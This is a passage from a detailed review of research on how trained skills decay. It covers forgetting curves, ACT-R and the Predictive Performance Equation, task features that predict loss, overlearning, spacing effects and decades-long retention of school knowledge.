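Data from short intervals often show a loss that slows over time. Tehranchi and colleagues cite an experiment by John Anderson on learning to program. People who repeated a problem immediately needed 46% of their original thinking time, a saving of 54%. The saving was 44% after a 20-minute delay and 33% after 24 hours, so it fell 10 percentage points in the first 20 minutes and only 11 more in the rest of the day. At the initial rate, a linear decline would have eliminated the saving in under two hours, and an exponential decline would have left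 almost none by the next day.

A power curve that counts time in minutes and matches the 20-minute result predicts a saving of 33% after 24 hours, the same figure Anderson found. This gives the power curve only limited support, because there are just two delays to match and the choice of minutes as the unit helps the fit.

Designers of training software have to choose a curve anyway. *PACE* (2026), which describes a system for training people to answer 9-1-1 emergency calls, uses a power curve. *Teaching According to Students' Aptitude* (2025), which describes a mathematics tutor, starts from an exponential curve, e^(−x), where x is the length of the break divided by a time constant. It then replaces this with 1/(1 + x) to reduce computation. The two are close for short breaks, but at x = 3 the exponential gives 5% and the replacement gives 25%. The derivation also contains an algebraic error,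 so the final formula predicts that a student will never forget anything she has fully mastered.

### Averages that nobody follows

Averaging people's scores can make forgetting seem to slow with time even when each person forgets at a constant rate. Suppose two trainees start with equal skill, and each month one loses half of her remaining skill while the other loses 5% of his. Both follow exponential curves. Their average falls by 27.5% in the first month but by only about 5% in the twelfth, because by then the faster forgetter has almost no skill left to lose.

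Averages can also make sudden losses look gradual. If one more trainee in a class of ten suddenly forgets a crucial step each month, the pass rate falls steadily by ten percentage points a month, even though no trainee has declined gradually.

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued similarly in 2000 that individuals learn along exponential curves, and that the power curve usually seen in practice data comes from averaging across people. Ritter and colleagues think the dispute makes little practical difference for learning, because the two curves have much the same implications over a human lifetime. The choice of curve can matter much more for forgetting, as the 36-month row of the table shows. A manager who fits a curve to a whole department's scores could therefore be badly wrong about how each person in it forgets.

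Meta-regression averages across tasks as well as people, so Tatel's straight line could fit the combined data reasonably well even if none of the skills studied fades in a straight line.

The loss also has a limit, since people can't forget more than they gained from training. In a collection of studies, the average rate of loss must fall as more groups approach their starting level, even if the others keep losing skill at the same pace. A straight line has no such limit, which is why the linear column of the table reaches −260%.

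### Massed and spaced practice in ACT-R

The curves so far treat training as a single event. In reality people practise many times, and a theory has to say how those occasions add up. ACT-R, short for Adaptive Control of Thought—Rational, is a theory of the mind that John Anderson developed and that researchers run as a computer program. It gives every fact in memory a base-level activation, B:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

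Here t₁ is the time since the first practice, t₂ the time since the second, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. The decay rate, d, is usually 0.5. Each practice leaves its own trace, each trace fades along a power curve, and the equation adds them up. People recall a fact faster and more reliably when its activation is higher.

Take two people who each practise 12 times. Ann does all 12 sessions in one day. Ben does one session a month for a year. Both then stop, and someone tests them six months after their last session. Measured in months, their activations are:

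- Ann: ln(12 × 6^(−0.5)) = ln 4.90 = 1.59
- Ben: ln(6^(−0.5) + 7^(−0.5) + … + 17^(−0.5)) = ln 3.67 = 1.30

The equation puts Ann ahead because all of her sessions are six months old and most of Ben's are older. In experiments on spacing, however, people who practise like Ben usually do better. Pavlik and Anderson, in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, acknowledge that the standard theory has no mechanism to produce this result. They changed the equation so that each session leaves a trace with its own decay rate, and the more active the memory is at the time, the faster that trace fades. All but one of Ann's sessions come while the memory is still fresh, whereas Ben's come after it has faded for a month, so the revised equation can put Ben ahead.

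The standard theory also predicts faster forgetting than people show. When Tehranchi and colleagues simulated the 14-step spreadsheet task with a full day of forgetting between sessions, the simulated learner took about 1,300 seconds on the first day and 2,200 on the second, whereas real people got faster. The simulation matched them best when time between sessions counted for only a twenty-fifth as much as time during them, and even then its typical error was 169 seconds. On that scale, six months away would count as about a week. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), who studied gaps of up to 400 days, also had to scale down the time between sessions.

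This correction shrinks every gap by the same factor, so Ann would still lead Ben by 0.29. It does weaken the case for pure trace decay, in which an hour should cause the same loss wherever the person spends it. One plausible reason for the difference is that less competes with a spreadsheet task outside the laboratory. Tehranchi and colleagues mention interference as a possible cause, but their simulation didn't include any.

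The activation equation applies to declarative memory, so it describes only part of most skills. But in the spreadsheet simulation, the declarative part accounted for nearly all of the improvement after the first day.

### The Predictive Performance Equation

The US Air Force wanted forecasts for individual trainees, so that instructors could schedule a refresher before someone fell below standard. *Knowledge Tracing and Prediction of Future Trainee Performance* (Jastrzembski, Gluck and Gunzelmann, 2006) described early work that researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory have since refined into the Predictive Performance Equation. According to *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models* (2018), the equation combines elements of ACT-R, the Bjorks' theory and an earlier General Performance Equation.

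The calculation has three steps:

- activation = N^0.1 × T^(−d)
- d = b + m × the average of 1 ÷ ln(gap + e)
- performance = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((threshold − activation) ÷ s))

N is the number of practices, and T is their average age, weighted so that recent ones count for more. Activation therefore rises with practice and falls with time, as in ACT-R. The second step accounts for spacing by adjusting the decay rate, d, according to the gaps between successive practices. The rate rises towards b + m when the gaps are short and falls towards b when they are long. In this step, e is about 2.718. The third step turns activation into a score between 0 and 1, with s controlling how sharply the score changes near the threshold.

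For Ann and Ben, the weighted ages of practice are 6 and about 10.8 months. As an illustration, if b is 0.1, m is 0.3 and Ann's sessions were an hour apart, Ben's activation is 0.16 and Ann's is 0.13, with time measured in seconds as in *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets*. Ben's slower decay more than makes up for his older practice. But his activation is higher only if m is more than about 0.7 times b, so the forecast depends on the values researchers estimate from data.

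Walsh, Gluck and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms underlying the spacing effect in learning*, compared the Predictive Performance Equation with two other models. Participants learned Japanese–English word pairs in massed or spaced sessions, then took a test 1 to 21 days later, with their answers corrected as they went. Those given spaced sessions had learned more slowly, but they remembered more at the start of the test and relearned faster during it. Only the equation was consistent with the faster relearning. This is good evidence for how it handles spacing, but it comes from vocabulary learning tested at most three weeks later.

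A harder test involved cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In *Predicting Performance in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Gluck, Collins and colleagues (2019) had students with German driving licences, which require CPR training, perform CPR on a manikin that scored them from 0 to 100%, with 75% counting as proficient. Of the 35 who completed the first three sessions, only two were proficient at the start, and many scored below 25%. Most reached the standard after retraining. Eight weeks later, scores had dropped, but many were still close to the maximum.

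At first, the equation predicted scores that were too high for nearly everyone, because its starting values came from an earlier CPR study whose participants were more skilled. Its errors shrank over the first session as each student's results were added. When the researchers used the first two sessions to predict the third, adding an assumed score of 75% from the time of the driving licence made the predictions worse. Guessing someone's past skill may therefore be less useful than leaving it out.

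Gluck and colleagues then predicted what each student would score about a year after the third session. They published these predictions before the students returned, which is the right way to test a forecast, but it means the paper can't show whether the predictions were accurate. Its results support using the equation to track people who are tested repeatedly, but don't establish that it can predict performance after a year without practice.

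*Parameter correlations in the predictive performance equation* warns that the equation's estimated values can be correlated. Quite different combinations of b, m and the threshold may then fit the same scores, so an instructor shouldn't read a trainee's value of b as a personal rate of forgetting. Cross and Wood (2026) used data from the language-learning app Duolingo to build combinations of very simple models, which matched and sometimes beat existing models with much less computation. A small neural network did better than all of them when it had enough data. An advantage of the Predictive Performance Equation is that a person can see why it makes a forecast, but nobody has shown that forgetting has to follow its formula.

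## Which kinds of task fade fastest?

Someone with no test scores to put into a forecasting equation can predict how fast a skill will fade only from the kind of task. Researchers have compared physical skills with mental ones, real tasks with laboratory ones and simple tasks with complex ones. Most of the differences are small or uncertain, partly because these features tend to occur together. In the data that Arthur and colleagues collected, for example, 59% of the results for physical skills came from real tasks such as typing, compared with 24% for mental skills.

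### Average losses and monthly rates

Arthur and colleagues split their 178 data points by one feature at a time and averaged the loss in each group. Each group's number of data points is in brackets.

| Less loss | Average d | More loss | Average d | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | −0.75 (69) | Cognitive tasks | −1.15 (109) | 0.40 |
| Speed measures | −0.32 (33) | Accuracy measures | −1.00 (145) | 0.68 |
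| Natural tasks | −0.93 (67) | Artificial tasks | −0.98 (111) | 0.05 |
| Closed-loop tasks | −0.71 (58) | Open-loop tasks | −1.04 (120) | 0.33 |
| Recognition tests | −0.85 (19) | Recall tests | −0.96 (159) | 0.11 |
| Same test conditions | −0.94 (174) | Changed test conditions | −2.07 (4) | 1.13 |
| Job performance | −0.77 (21) | Tests of learning | −1.04 (157) | 0.27 |

These averages pool every retention interval, from under a day to over a year, so they don't show how fast each kind of task fades. If two skills both fade by 0.1 standard deviations a month, but researchers test one after a month and the other after six, the losses will be 0.1 and 0.6, and the second skill will look far more fragile. Arthur and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't account for the interval. They also couldn't separate the effects of the task features, because some combinations had only a handful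 of data points or none.

Tatel did compare rates, by adding two terms to the meta-regression:

predicted d = a + (b × months) + (c × feature) + (e × months × feature)

Here "feature" might be 0 for a laboratory task and 1 for a real-world task. Laboratory skills then change by b a month and real-world skills by b + e, so the interaction term e is the difference between the two rates. Because losses are negative, a positive e means that skills with the feature fade more slowly.

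| Feature | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world rather than laboratory task | 0.11* | 0.07 | not tested |
| Open-loop rather than closed-loop task | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11* |
| More separate steps (per point) | 0.03* | 0.02 | 0.06* |
| More coordination between steps (per point) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07* |
| More changeable conditions (per point) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06* |

The asterisks mark statistically significant results. Across these and the other features Tatel examined, 17 of 40 interaction terms were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two, so some features of the task or the study seem to matter. But Tatel tested each feature separately, so a single underlying difference could produce significant results in several rows.

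### Mental and physical skills

In the 1998 analysis, a physical task requires strength, endurance or coordination, while a cognitive task requires perception, problem solving or decisions. Arthur and colleagues expected physical skills to last longer because they counted mental rehearsal as practice and left out studies that used it. Such rehearsal should otherwise help protect cognitive skills.

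Skills fade more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, by 0.40 standard deviations. Without practice, an average trainee would fall to about the 23rd percentile of the original group on a physical task and about the 13th on a cognitive one.

Some of that gap probably comes from how researchers scored the tasks. Speed measures showed much smaller losses, and they made up 28% of the physical results but only 13% of the cognitive ones. Based on the averages in the table, that imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 0.10, a quarter of the total.

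The true losses on cognitive tasks also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.83. If they follow a bell curve, about three in ten were smaller than the average physical loss. Only 26 of the 109 cognitive results came from mental skills that people use outside a laboratory, and the other 83 came from artificial tasks. The cognitive average of −1.15 is therefore a poor estimate of how much skill an accountant or an engineer would lose.

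Tatel included only skills with a physical part, so can't settle the question, but reports figures from Wang and colleagues' analysis of organisational training. Performance fell by 0.35 on tasks with high mental and low physical demands, and rose by 0.23 on tasks with low mental and high physical demands. The direction agrees with the 1998 result, though the gain probably reflects unrecorded practice or relearning during the test.

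On balance, mental skills probably fade faster, which would fit the theory that facts fade sooner than habits. Stronger evidence would come from testing both kinds of skill in the same people, as researchers have done with airline pilots.

### Speed and accuracy

Accuracy measures showed three times as much loss as speed measures, which looks like a large gap. Arthur and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would fade faster, reasoning that it often reaches its maximum before people have finished learning. But an earlier review of motor skills for space flight found that astronauts' ability to finish a task within a set time deteriorated faster than their accuracy.

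The 33 speed results came from only 637 people, an average of 19 per result. The monthly rates in Tatel's larger collection don't differ significantly.

Speed and accuracy are ways of scoring a task rather than kinds of task, so we can't conclude that jobs requiring speed need less refresher training.

### Real tasks and laboratory tasks

Natural tasks are those people perform outside a laboratory, such as typing, playing the piano or flying on instruments. Artificial tasks include solving mazes and following a moving target with a pointer. Arthur and colleagues expected people to retain natural tasks better because people care more about them, and because they tend to be more complex and require deeper processing as a result.

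The 1998 data show no meaningful difference between the groups. The gap was 0.05, while the true losses within each group varied with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the paper was too generous in declaring its hypothesis supported.

Tatel compared 554 results from real-world tasks with 275 from laboratory tasks and found that accuracy declined 0.11 standard deviations a month more slowly on the real-world tasks (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.15). Over six months, that difference adds up to about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The advantage over laboratory tasks was similar for medical and dental skills (0.12), military and transport skills (0.16) and sports (0.18), so there is little sign that one kind of real-world skill outlasts another.

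On speed measures, real-world tasks had a smaller advantage of 0.07 a month, which could be due to chance. The speed estimates for finer categories are too imprecise to tell us much. The estimate for sports, for example, is based on nine results and has a confidence interval from −7.97 to 3.87.

If real skills do last longer, the cause may be extra practice rather than the skills themselves. Medical students probably get more unrecorded practice between tests than volunteers who learn a laboratory game, and people may train for longer on a skill they expect to need. Either way, the result is a reason not to apply forgetting rates from laboratory games directly to working professionals.

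### Complex tasks

In a 1987 review of skills that matter to the military, the psychologist Marshall Farr argued that people remember complex but well-organised tasks better than simple ones, because the complex tasks take more mental effort to learn.

Farr also complained that nobody had a satisfactory definition of complexity. Tatel used one that Wood had published in 1986, which divides it into three parts:

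- Component complexity is the number of distinct steps.
- Coordinative complexity covers how much the steps depend on sequence, speed and intensity of effort.
- Dynamic complexity is how much the conditions change during the task.

Tatel and Phillip Ackerman rated each task from 1 to 3 on each part of complexity. All nine interaction terms were positive, meaning that the more complex tasks faded more slowly, though only four were statistically significant. Among tasks scored for accuracy, a task rated 3 for the number of steps is predicted to fade by 0.06 standard deviations a month less than one rated 1, a difference of 0.36 after half a year.

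Wang and colleagues' results mostly follow the same pattern. According to Tatel, they found average losses of 0.50 on tasks with few steps and 0.26 on tasks with many. The loss was 0.61 in stable conditions and 0.20 in highly changeable ones. Coordination was the exception, with a loss of 0.29 on tasks that demanded little of it and 0.45 on tasks that demanded a lot.

This is decent evidence against the idea that complex skills fade faster, but weaker evidence that complexity protects them. Real-world tasks tend to be more complex than laboratory ones, so either feature could explain the better retention. The results also don't contradict the larger losses on cognitive tasks, because complexity in this sense differs from mental difficulty. A surgical procedure can have many steps and still rely mostly on trained movements.

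Tatel also looked at the physical abilities a task requires, but reached no firm conclusion. Accuracy seemed to fade more slowly on tasks that involve coordinating the whole body, but only five of the results for these tasks covered intervals of two months or more. On mixed measures, tasks requiring dexterity seemed to fade faster, but all but four of the 180 results came from such tasks.

### The dispute over closed and open loops

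Closed-loop tasks have a fixed sequence of separate steps and a clear end, like a preflight check or taking a rifle apart. Open-loop tasks are continuous or have no set end, like keeping a sight on a moving target or solving a problem. (Engineers use the terms differently. To them, following a target is closed-loop control, because the person responds to feedback.)

For decades, reviewers agreed that people retain open-loop (continuous) skills better than skills made up of separate steps. Jack Adams reached this conclusion in 1964, and Farr's review supported it. One plausible reason is that someone following a target makes the same kinds of correction hundreds of times in a session, and so gets far more practice than someone running through a checklist. Continuous tasks may also be remembered as a more unified whole. The difference may also arise because researchers notice a missed step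 more easily than a small lapse in a continuous task.

Arthur and colleagues expected larger losses on closed-loop tasks but found the reverse, with a loss of 0.71 on closed-loop tasks and 1.04 on open-loop tasks. They suspected that the mix of studies was responsible. Cognitive tasks and accuracy measures both showed larger losses, and both were more common in the open-loop data. Cognitive tasks accounted for 85 of the 120 open-loop data points and 24 of the 58 closed-loop ones, while accuracy measures accounted for 108 and 37.

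A rough calculation supports their explanation. Suppose the type of loop makes no difference, and every physical or cognitive task shows the average loss for its kind. The open-loop group would show 0.12 more loss than the closed-loop group because it contains more cognitive tasks. The same calculation for speed and accuracy gives 0.18. Together, the two figures account for about 0.30 of the 0.33 gap, although adding them probably double-counts a little, since physical tasks were more often scored for speed.

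This adjustment removes the reversal, but the two kinds of task then come out about equal, without the open-loop advantage that Adams and Farr described.

Wang and colleagues did find that open-loop tasks fade less, with losses of 0.30 against 0.44 for closed-loop tasks. Tatel's results depend on the measure. For accuracy, the two kinds of skill faded at almost the same monthly rate. The difference was 0.01 (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.04), so a large effect is unlikely. For speed, open-loop skills seemed to fade more slowly, but the difference was not significant. Only mixed measures showed a clear open-loop advantage, of 0.11 a month.

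That last figure is suspiciously large. Over a year it comes to 1.3 standard deviations, about as much as the whole average loss on mixed measures. Since the mixed results came mostly from medical and dental tasks, the figure may reflect differences between particular procedures. Tatel also notes that open-loop tasks give people more chance to relearn during the test, which could make a faded skill look well preserved.

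So whether a task is open-loop or closed-loop is a poor guide to how long people will remember it. The early reviewers were probably right about the motor tasks they had seen, such as tracking, but their rule doesn't seem to hold for skills in general.

### When the test differs from the training

The largest gap in the 1998 table is between tests that matched the training and tests that didn't. Arthur and colleagues counted any change in location or procedure as a mismatch. They ranked the similarity between training and test as the most important influence on decay and advised trainers to make training resemble the job as closely as possible.

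The advice is sensible, but four data points from 98 people can't support the ranking. It is also unclear how much of the extra loss was due to decay. A physician who trains on a manikin and is tested on a patient might do worse even on the day the course ends. To separate decay from the effect of the new conditions, researchers would need to test some people in those conditions immediately and others after a delay.

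The type of test had a much smaller effect, with recognition and recall tests differing by only 0.11. Farr had given the method of testing the highest possible rating for influence on retention, but may have had a wider range of methods in mind.

People also lost less when researchers measured performance on the job than when they gave tests of learning, which are mostly written. Arthur and colleagues suggest that this is because job measures usually involve natural tasks. Their results make that unlikely, since the loss differed by 0.05 between natural and artificial tasks but by 0.27 between the two kinds of measure.

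### Judging a task by several features at once

The US Army's User's Decision Aid, which Rose and colleagues described in 1985, is a questionnaire for instructors, who have to deal with whole tasks rather than single features. Its questions cover features such as the number of steps, whether their order matters, whether soldiers can consult a written aid, whether they face a time limit, and how much they have to memorise. Each answer earns points, and the total predicts what share of soldiers will still be able to perform the task after a given time without practice.

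The predicted pass rate should be higher for a short task that soldiers do with instructions in front of them than for a long procedure they must recite from memory under a time limit, because a soldier who can read the next step doesn't need to remember it. The prediction is only for a group, so an instructor would still need to test individuals to find out who needs a refresher.

### A naval command game after eight weeks

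Few experiments combine a mentally demanding task with a long break. In *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) taught people to play Jane's Fleet Command, a computer simulation of modern naval warfare. Players direct ships, aircraft and submarines in real time, and must plan, set priorities and divide their attention. The final analysis covered 192 people, mostly young adults from two American universities.

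Everyone had ten one-hour sessions. The spaced group (100 people) trained over two weeks and the massed group (92 people) over one. After eight weeks without playing, both groups returned to the mission they had last practised. Players gained points for destroying enemy forces and completing goals, and lost points for destroying friendly or neutral forces. The maximum score was 100, and scores could fall below −100. Before any instruction, both groups had averaged about −90 on an easier mission.

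| | End of training | Eight weeks later | Change | Change as d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaced practice | 20.06 | 19.01 | −1.05 | −0.06 |
| Massed practice | 15.57 | 11.01 | −4.56 | −0.25 |

The spaced group lost almost nothing. After adjusting for scores at the end of training, the researchers found a statistically significant difference between the groups. This difference may understate the benefit of spacing, because even the massed group spread its sessions over five days. However, the researchers could not assign everyone at random because of people's timetables.

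Even the massed group lost less than the 1998 analysis would suggest. The game is cognitive and open-loop, and its score mostly reflects good decisions rather than speed. The analysis linked each of these features to larger losses, and found an average loss of 0.65 after breaks of one to three months.

One reason may be that the scores were erratic. Players' scores at the end of training correlated at only 0.27 with their scores eight weeks later. Luck and noise widen the spread of scores, which makes d smaller. The players were also far from mastery, so they had less skill to lose than experts.

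On their return, the players also attempted a harder mission that they had never seen. Both groups did badly, averaging about −14, and spaced practice made no difference. There were no scores from before the break to compare with, but most of the problem was probably the mission's difficulty rather than the break, because the averages were still about −10 and −11 after four more practice sessions.

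During the eight weeks, some players watched short weekly videos of good and bad play. The videos didn't help them retain the practised mission, but viewers averaged about −11 on the new one, compared with −17 for everyone else. Some viewers had volunteered to watch, and they had already scored higher before the break. But the 60 players who had to watch did at least as well on the new mission as the volunteers, so the advantage wasn't only because keener people chose to watch.

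## Does learning a skill more thoroughly slow its loss?

People can learn a skill more thoroughly by practising more, or by spreading the same practice over a longer time. Spreading practice out helped players of the naval command game, but trainers more often hear the simpler advice to have learners keep practising after they first get the skill right.

### Practice after the first perfect attempt

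Overlearning is practice continued after the learner has first reached the required standard. Researchers usually express its degree as a percentage:

degree of overlearning = (extra trials ÷ trials needed to reach the standard) × 100

If a learner needs 10 trials to reach the standard and then does 5 more, that is 50% overlearning. Doing 10 more instead of 5 would be 100%.

The percentage of overlearning depends on whether researchers set the standard at one perfect trial or at two or three. Suppose a trainee has her first perfect trial on the 10th attempt and her third on the 12th, and stops after 15. She has overlearned by 50% if the standard is one perfect trial, but by 25% if it is three. Arthur and colleagues also suggest that overlearning may just be more learning, since accuracy can reach its maximum early.

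Driskell, Willis and Copper's (1992) meta-analysis, *Effect of Overlearning on Retention*, found that overlearning moderately improved retention. The benefit varied with the degree of overlearning, the type of task and the length of the break. Across 11 studies of cognitive tasks, the average benefit was d = 0.75, which places the average overlearner at about the 77th percentile of people who stopped practising earlier and took the same retention test.

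The benefit of learning a skill more thoroughly disappears after about five to six weeks, according to Driskell and Mullen's (1995) summary of the result for the US Army in *Simulation and Training for Stress Environments*. They therefore recommend that trainers provide more practice every three to four weeks. The benefit faded less on physical tasks.

For mental tasks, the five-to-six-week figure is an extrapolation. In *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention*, Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues (2005) reexamined the 11 cognitive studies and found that none had tested retention after more than four weeks, and nine had tested it after a week or less. Seven had used only one retention interval, so the apparent decline in the benefit over time could partly reflect differences between the studies. In two others, people did the extra practice on a later day, which added the effect of spacing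 and raised the average benefit.

### A machine gun after eight weeks

Schendel and Hagman tested overlearning on US Army reservists in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over Prolonged Retention Intervals* (1980), and published the experiment as a journal article in 1982. The soldiers learned to take apart and reassemble an M60 machine gun, a task with 35 scored steps. Each soldier practised until completing it once without an error, which typically took about half an hour.

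One group of 14 then stopped practicing. A second group of 10 immediately did the same number of trials again (100% overlearning), which took another 15 to 20 minutes. A third group of 12 did the same amount of extra practice four weeks later. All three groups tried the task again eight weeks after the first session.

| Extra practice | Errors on first attempt after eight weeks | Trials needed to reach a perfect one |
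|---|---|---|
| None | 6.21 | 2.43 |
| Immediately | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| Four weeks later | 2.67 | 1.58 |

Extra practice cut the number of errors by more than half. Most soldiers who did the extra practice right away made no errors during it, but their average time still fell from about 190 seconds to 152.

The two groups with extra practice did about equally well on the test. Schendel and Hagman concluded that the army might hold half as many refresher sessions and double the practice in each. Their experiment supports this only weakly. As they acknowledge in a footnote, one group had last practised eight weeks before the test and the other only four, so the schedule and the length of the break changed together. The instructors also gave no demonstration at the four-week session, and only five of the 12 soldiers were performing without errors by the end. With groups this small, a moderate difference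 could easily have gone unnoticed.

The case for overlearning itself is stronger. On a task where misplacing a part matters, a quarter of an hour of extra practice prevented about four errors two months later.

### How the benefit shrinks

Rohrer and colleagues ran two experiments with American college students to test whether overlearning still helps after longer intervals. In the first, 130 students learned which country each of 10 obscure cities is in. Some had 5 one-minute trials and others had 20. On each trial, students wrote down the countries they could remember and then saw the answers. They returned for a test one, three or nine weeks later.

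In the second experiment, 88 students studied for the same total time, but some learned 10 unusual English words and others 20, so those with the short list could spend about twice as long on each word. The students took the test one or four weeks later.

| Group | Last learning trial | One week later | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cities, 5 trials | 85% | 31% | 17% (nine weeks) |
| 10 cities, 20 trials | 97% | 70% | 24% (nine weeks) |
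| 20 words | 70% | 38% | 18% (four weeks) |
| 10 words | 97% | 64% | 22% (four weeks) |

In the first experiment, students who studied for 15 extra minutes recalled about four more countries than the others after one week, but less than one more after nine weeks. Between the first week and the ninth, the students who had overlearned lost about two-thirds of what they could recall, while the others lost less than half.

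Overlearning seems to have postponed most of the loss. In the first week after training, the overlearners fell by 27 percentage points and the others by 54. The comparison starts after that week, so it doesn't show that overlearning makes people forget faster. Over the whole nine weeks, the groups lost similar shares of their final learning score, about 75% and 80%.

The gap at nine weeks was not statistically significant, but with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a small lasting benefit. Its design may also have exaggerated the benefit, because most of the students with 5 trials never had a perfect one. A proper control group would have reached the standard before stopping.

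The second experiment shows a drawback of overlearning when time is limited. After a week, students with the short list remembered a larger share of it, but those with the long list remembered more words in total (7.5 against 6.4). After four weeks, the long-list group still remembered more, at 3.5 words against 2.2. Learning more items less thoroughly would therefore work better for building a vocabulary, but not for a safety procedure in which every step must be remembered. Rohrer and colleagues accept that overlearning may be worthwhile when forgetting has dire consequences.

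They also caution that their results come from pairs of words. More abstract skills, such as mathematical procedures, might benefit for longer.

Experiments with physical tasks suggest that the benefit of extra training can last for months. Gawron (2019) describes several in *The Doing*, a review for the MITRE Corporation. In a 1971 experiment by Melnick, 80 students learned to balance on an unstable board. Four weeks later, those with 200% overlearning had retained more than those with none. Youngling and colleagues (1968) trained people on simulated space missions and tested them after 30 to 120 days. The group with 60 training trials lost twice as much as the group with 120.

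Even a large difference in practice can eventually stop mattering. Ammons and colleagues (1958) gave 465 students either one hour or eight hours of practice at a tracking task, in which they kept correcting the position of a moving marker. The students with eight hours were better at first, but after two years without practice the groups did not differ.

### Why the 1998 meta-analysis can't settle it

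Arthur and colleagues found that overlearning had almost no effect on skill decay, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, but only 30 of their 178 data points included information about overlearning. They had predicted that it would reduce decay, and the reviewer Marshall Farr had rated it one of the strongest influences.

They also measured overlearning on an awkward scale taken from Driskell and colleagues, which divides the overlearning group's practice by the combined practice of that group and a comparison group. If the comparison group's practice counts as 100%, then 50% overlearning becomes 150 ÷ (150 + 100), or 60%. Similarly, 100% overlearning becomes 67% and 200% becomes 75%, so tripling the practice looks like a small change. The article describes zero as no overlearning, but by its formula two groups with equal practice would score 50%.

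The results were also too inconsistent to show a trend. The article lists 66.7% and 67% as separate degrees of overlearning, although these are probably the same amount rounded differently. Their average losses were 1.52 and 1.35, a difference of more than half the range of averages across all the degrees that could be analysed (1.24 to 1.52).

All of these losses were larger than the overall average of 0.95. The studies that reported overlearning probably differed from the rest in their tasks and tests, so these losses don't show that overlearning is harmful. Arthur and colleagues rightly warn that their weak result may be misleading. The experiments that trained people on one task to different degrees are much better evidence.

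### Spreading the same practice out

Rohrer and colleagues recommend saving the extra practice for another day, because people tend to remember more when they spread their study over several sessions. This is called the spacing effect. Donovan and Radosevich (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*, combined 63 studies and found an average advantage of 0.46 standard deviations for spaced over massed practice. That would put the average person who spaced their practice at about the 68th percentile of those who massed it. The advantage depended on the kind of task.

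Researchers have studied spacing for more than a century, but mostly over short periods. Three members of Rohrer's group complain in the Association for Psychological Science's *Temporal Spacing and Learning* that very few researchers have tested memory after even one week.

*Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda, Vul and colleagues, 2008) reports an unusually large experiment in which more than 1,350 people learned a set of facts, reviewed them after a gap of up to three and a half months, and took a final test up to a year after the review. The researchers varied both the gap and the delay before the test, so they could find the best gap for each delay.

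Memory Key, a website about memory research, lists the best gaps:

| Time from review to test | Best gap between first study and review | Gap as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 day | 14% |
| One month | 11 days | about a third |
| 70 days | 3 weeks | 30% |
| One year | 3 weeks | 6% |

People who need to remember something for longer should therefore wait longer before reviewing it, but the best gap grows more slowly than the delay. Cepeda and colleagues put it at about 20 to 40% of a one-week delay and about 5 to 10% of a one-year delay (roughly 18 to 37 days). The one-day gap in the table is slightly below their range for a week, probably because they tested only certain gaps and estimated the range from a curve fitted to the results.

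With study time held constant, the best gap between study and review improved recall by 64% and recognition by 26%. Performance rose as the gap increased towards the best length and fell gradually beyond it, so a learner who waits a little too long should not lose much.

A plausible explanation is that a review adds little while the material is still fresh, as in Pavlik and Anderson's revised activation equation. After a very long gap, the learner has forgotten so much that the review is almost like starting again, so the best gap is somewhere in between. Reviewing after some forgetting helps more when the test is later.

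An earlier meta-analysis by Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), covering 839 comparisons from 317 experiments, also found that the best gap lengthened with the time until the test. The 2008 experiment is better evidence for how long the gap should be, because it varied both the gap and the time until the test within one design.

These gaps apply to remembering facts after a single review, so a surgeon shouldn't schedule simulator sessions by them. The machine-gun experiment found no advantage for the later session, although its design would have made an advantage hard to detect. Spacing is still the safer choice for someone who has a fixed number of hours to practise and wants the skill to last.

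### Knowledge learned over years

Professional education spaces learning over much longer periods. Students study material in one course, use it in another and return to it years later. It would be impractical to assign people randomly to such an education and test them for half a century, so researchers have tested former students instead.

In *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick reported on 733 people who had studied Spanish at school or university. Some were still taking it or had just finished, and others had taken their last course up to 50 years earlier. He tested their reading comprehension, vocabulary and grammar, and asked about their courses, their grades and how much Spanish they had used since.

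Spanish test scores fell for the first three to six years after people's last course, then stayed about the same until roughly year 30, when they began to decline again. Bahrick proposed that some of what people learn enters a "permastore", where it survives for decades without use. People who had taken more Spanish and earned better grades remembered more throughout the 50 years. Participants could still access a large part of what they had learned, though they showed more of it on recognition tests than on recall tests.

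In *Lifetime Maintenance of High School Mathematics Content* (1991), Bahrick and Lynda Hall compared the algebra and geometry scores of more than 1,700 people who had taken the courses up to 50 years earlier. People who had gone on to study calculus or higher mathematics at university had lost very little algebra after 50 years, even if they had hardly used it since. After the same interval, people who had done equally well at school but taken no university mathematics scored little better than guessing.

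This is the most important comparison for mental skills because algebra involves solving problems as well as remembering facts. Calculus students rearrange equations week after week while learning something else, so they get years of spaced practice after first learning algebra, unlike someone who spends 15 more minutes on a list of cities.

Martin Conway, Gillian Cohen and Nicola Stanhope studied a shorter period in *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education* (1991). They tested 373 people who had finished a cognitive psychology course at the Open University in Britain between a few months and more than ten years earlier. Memory for names and concepts declined for about three to four years, with names fading faster, and then levelled off above the level expected from guessing.

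On questions about research methods, however, people who had finished the course many years earlier did about as well as people who had finished recently.

Practice probably helps explain why psychology graduates remember research methods well. They study methods in several courses and use them when they run experiments, but may come across a particular researcher's name only once. Some may also have used statistics at work. The result suggests that knowledge of research methods can last, but it doesn't show that graduates could still design a sound experiment or find the flaw in someone else's.

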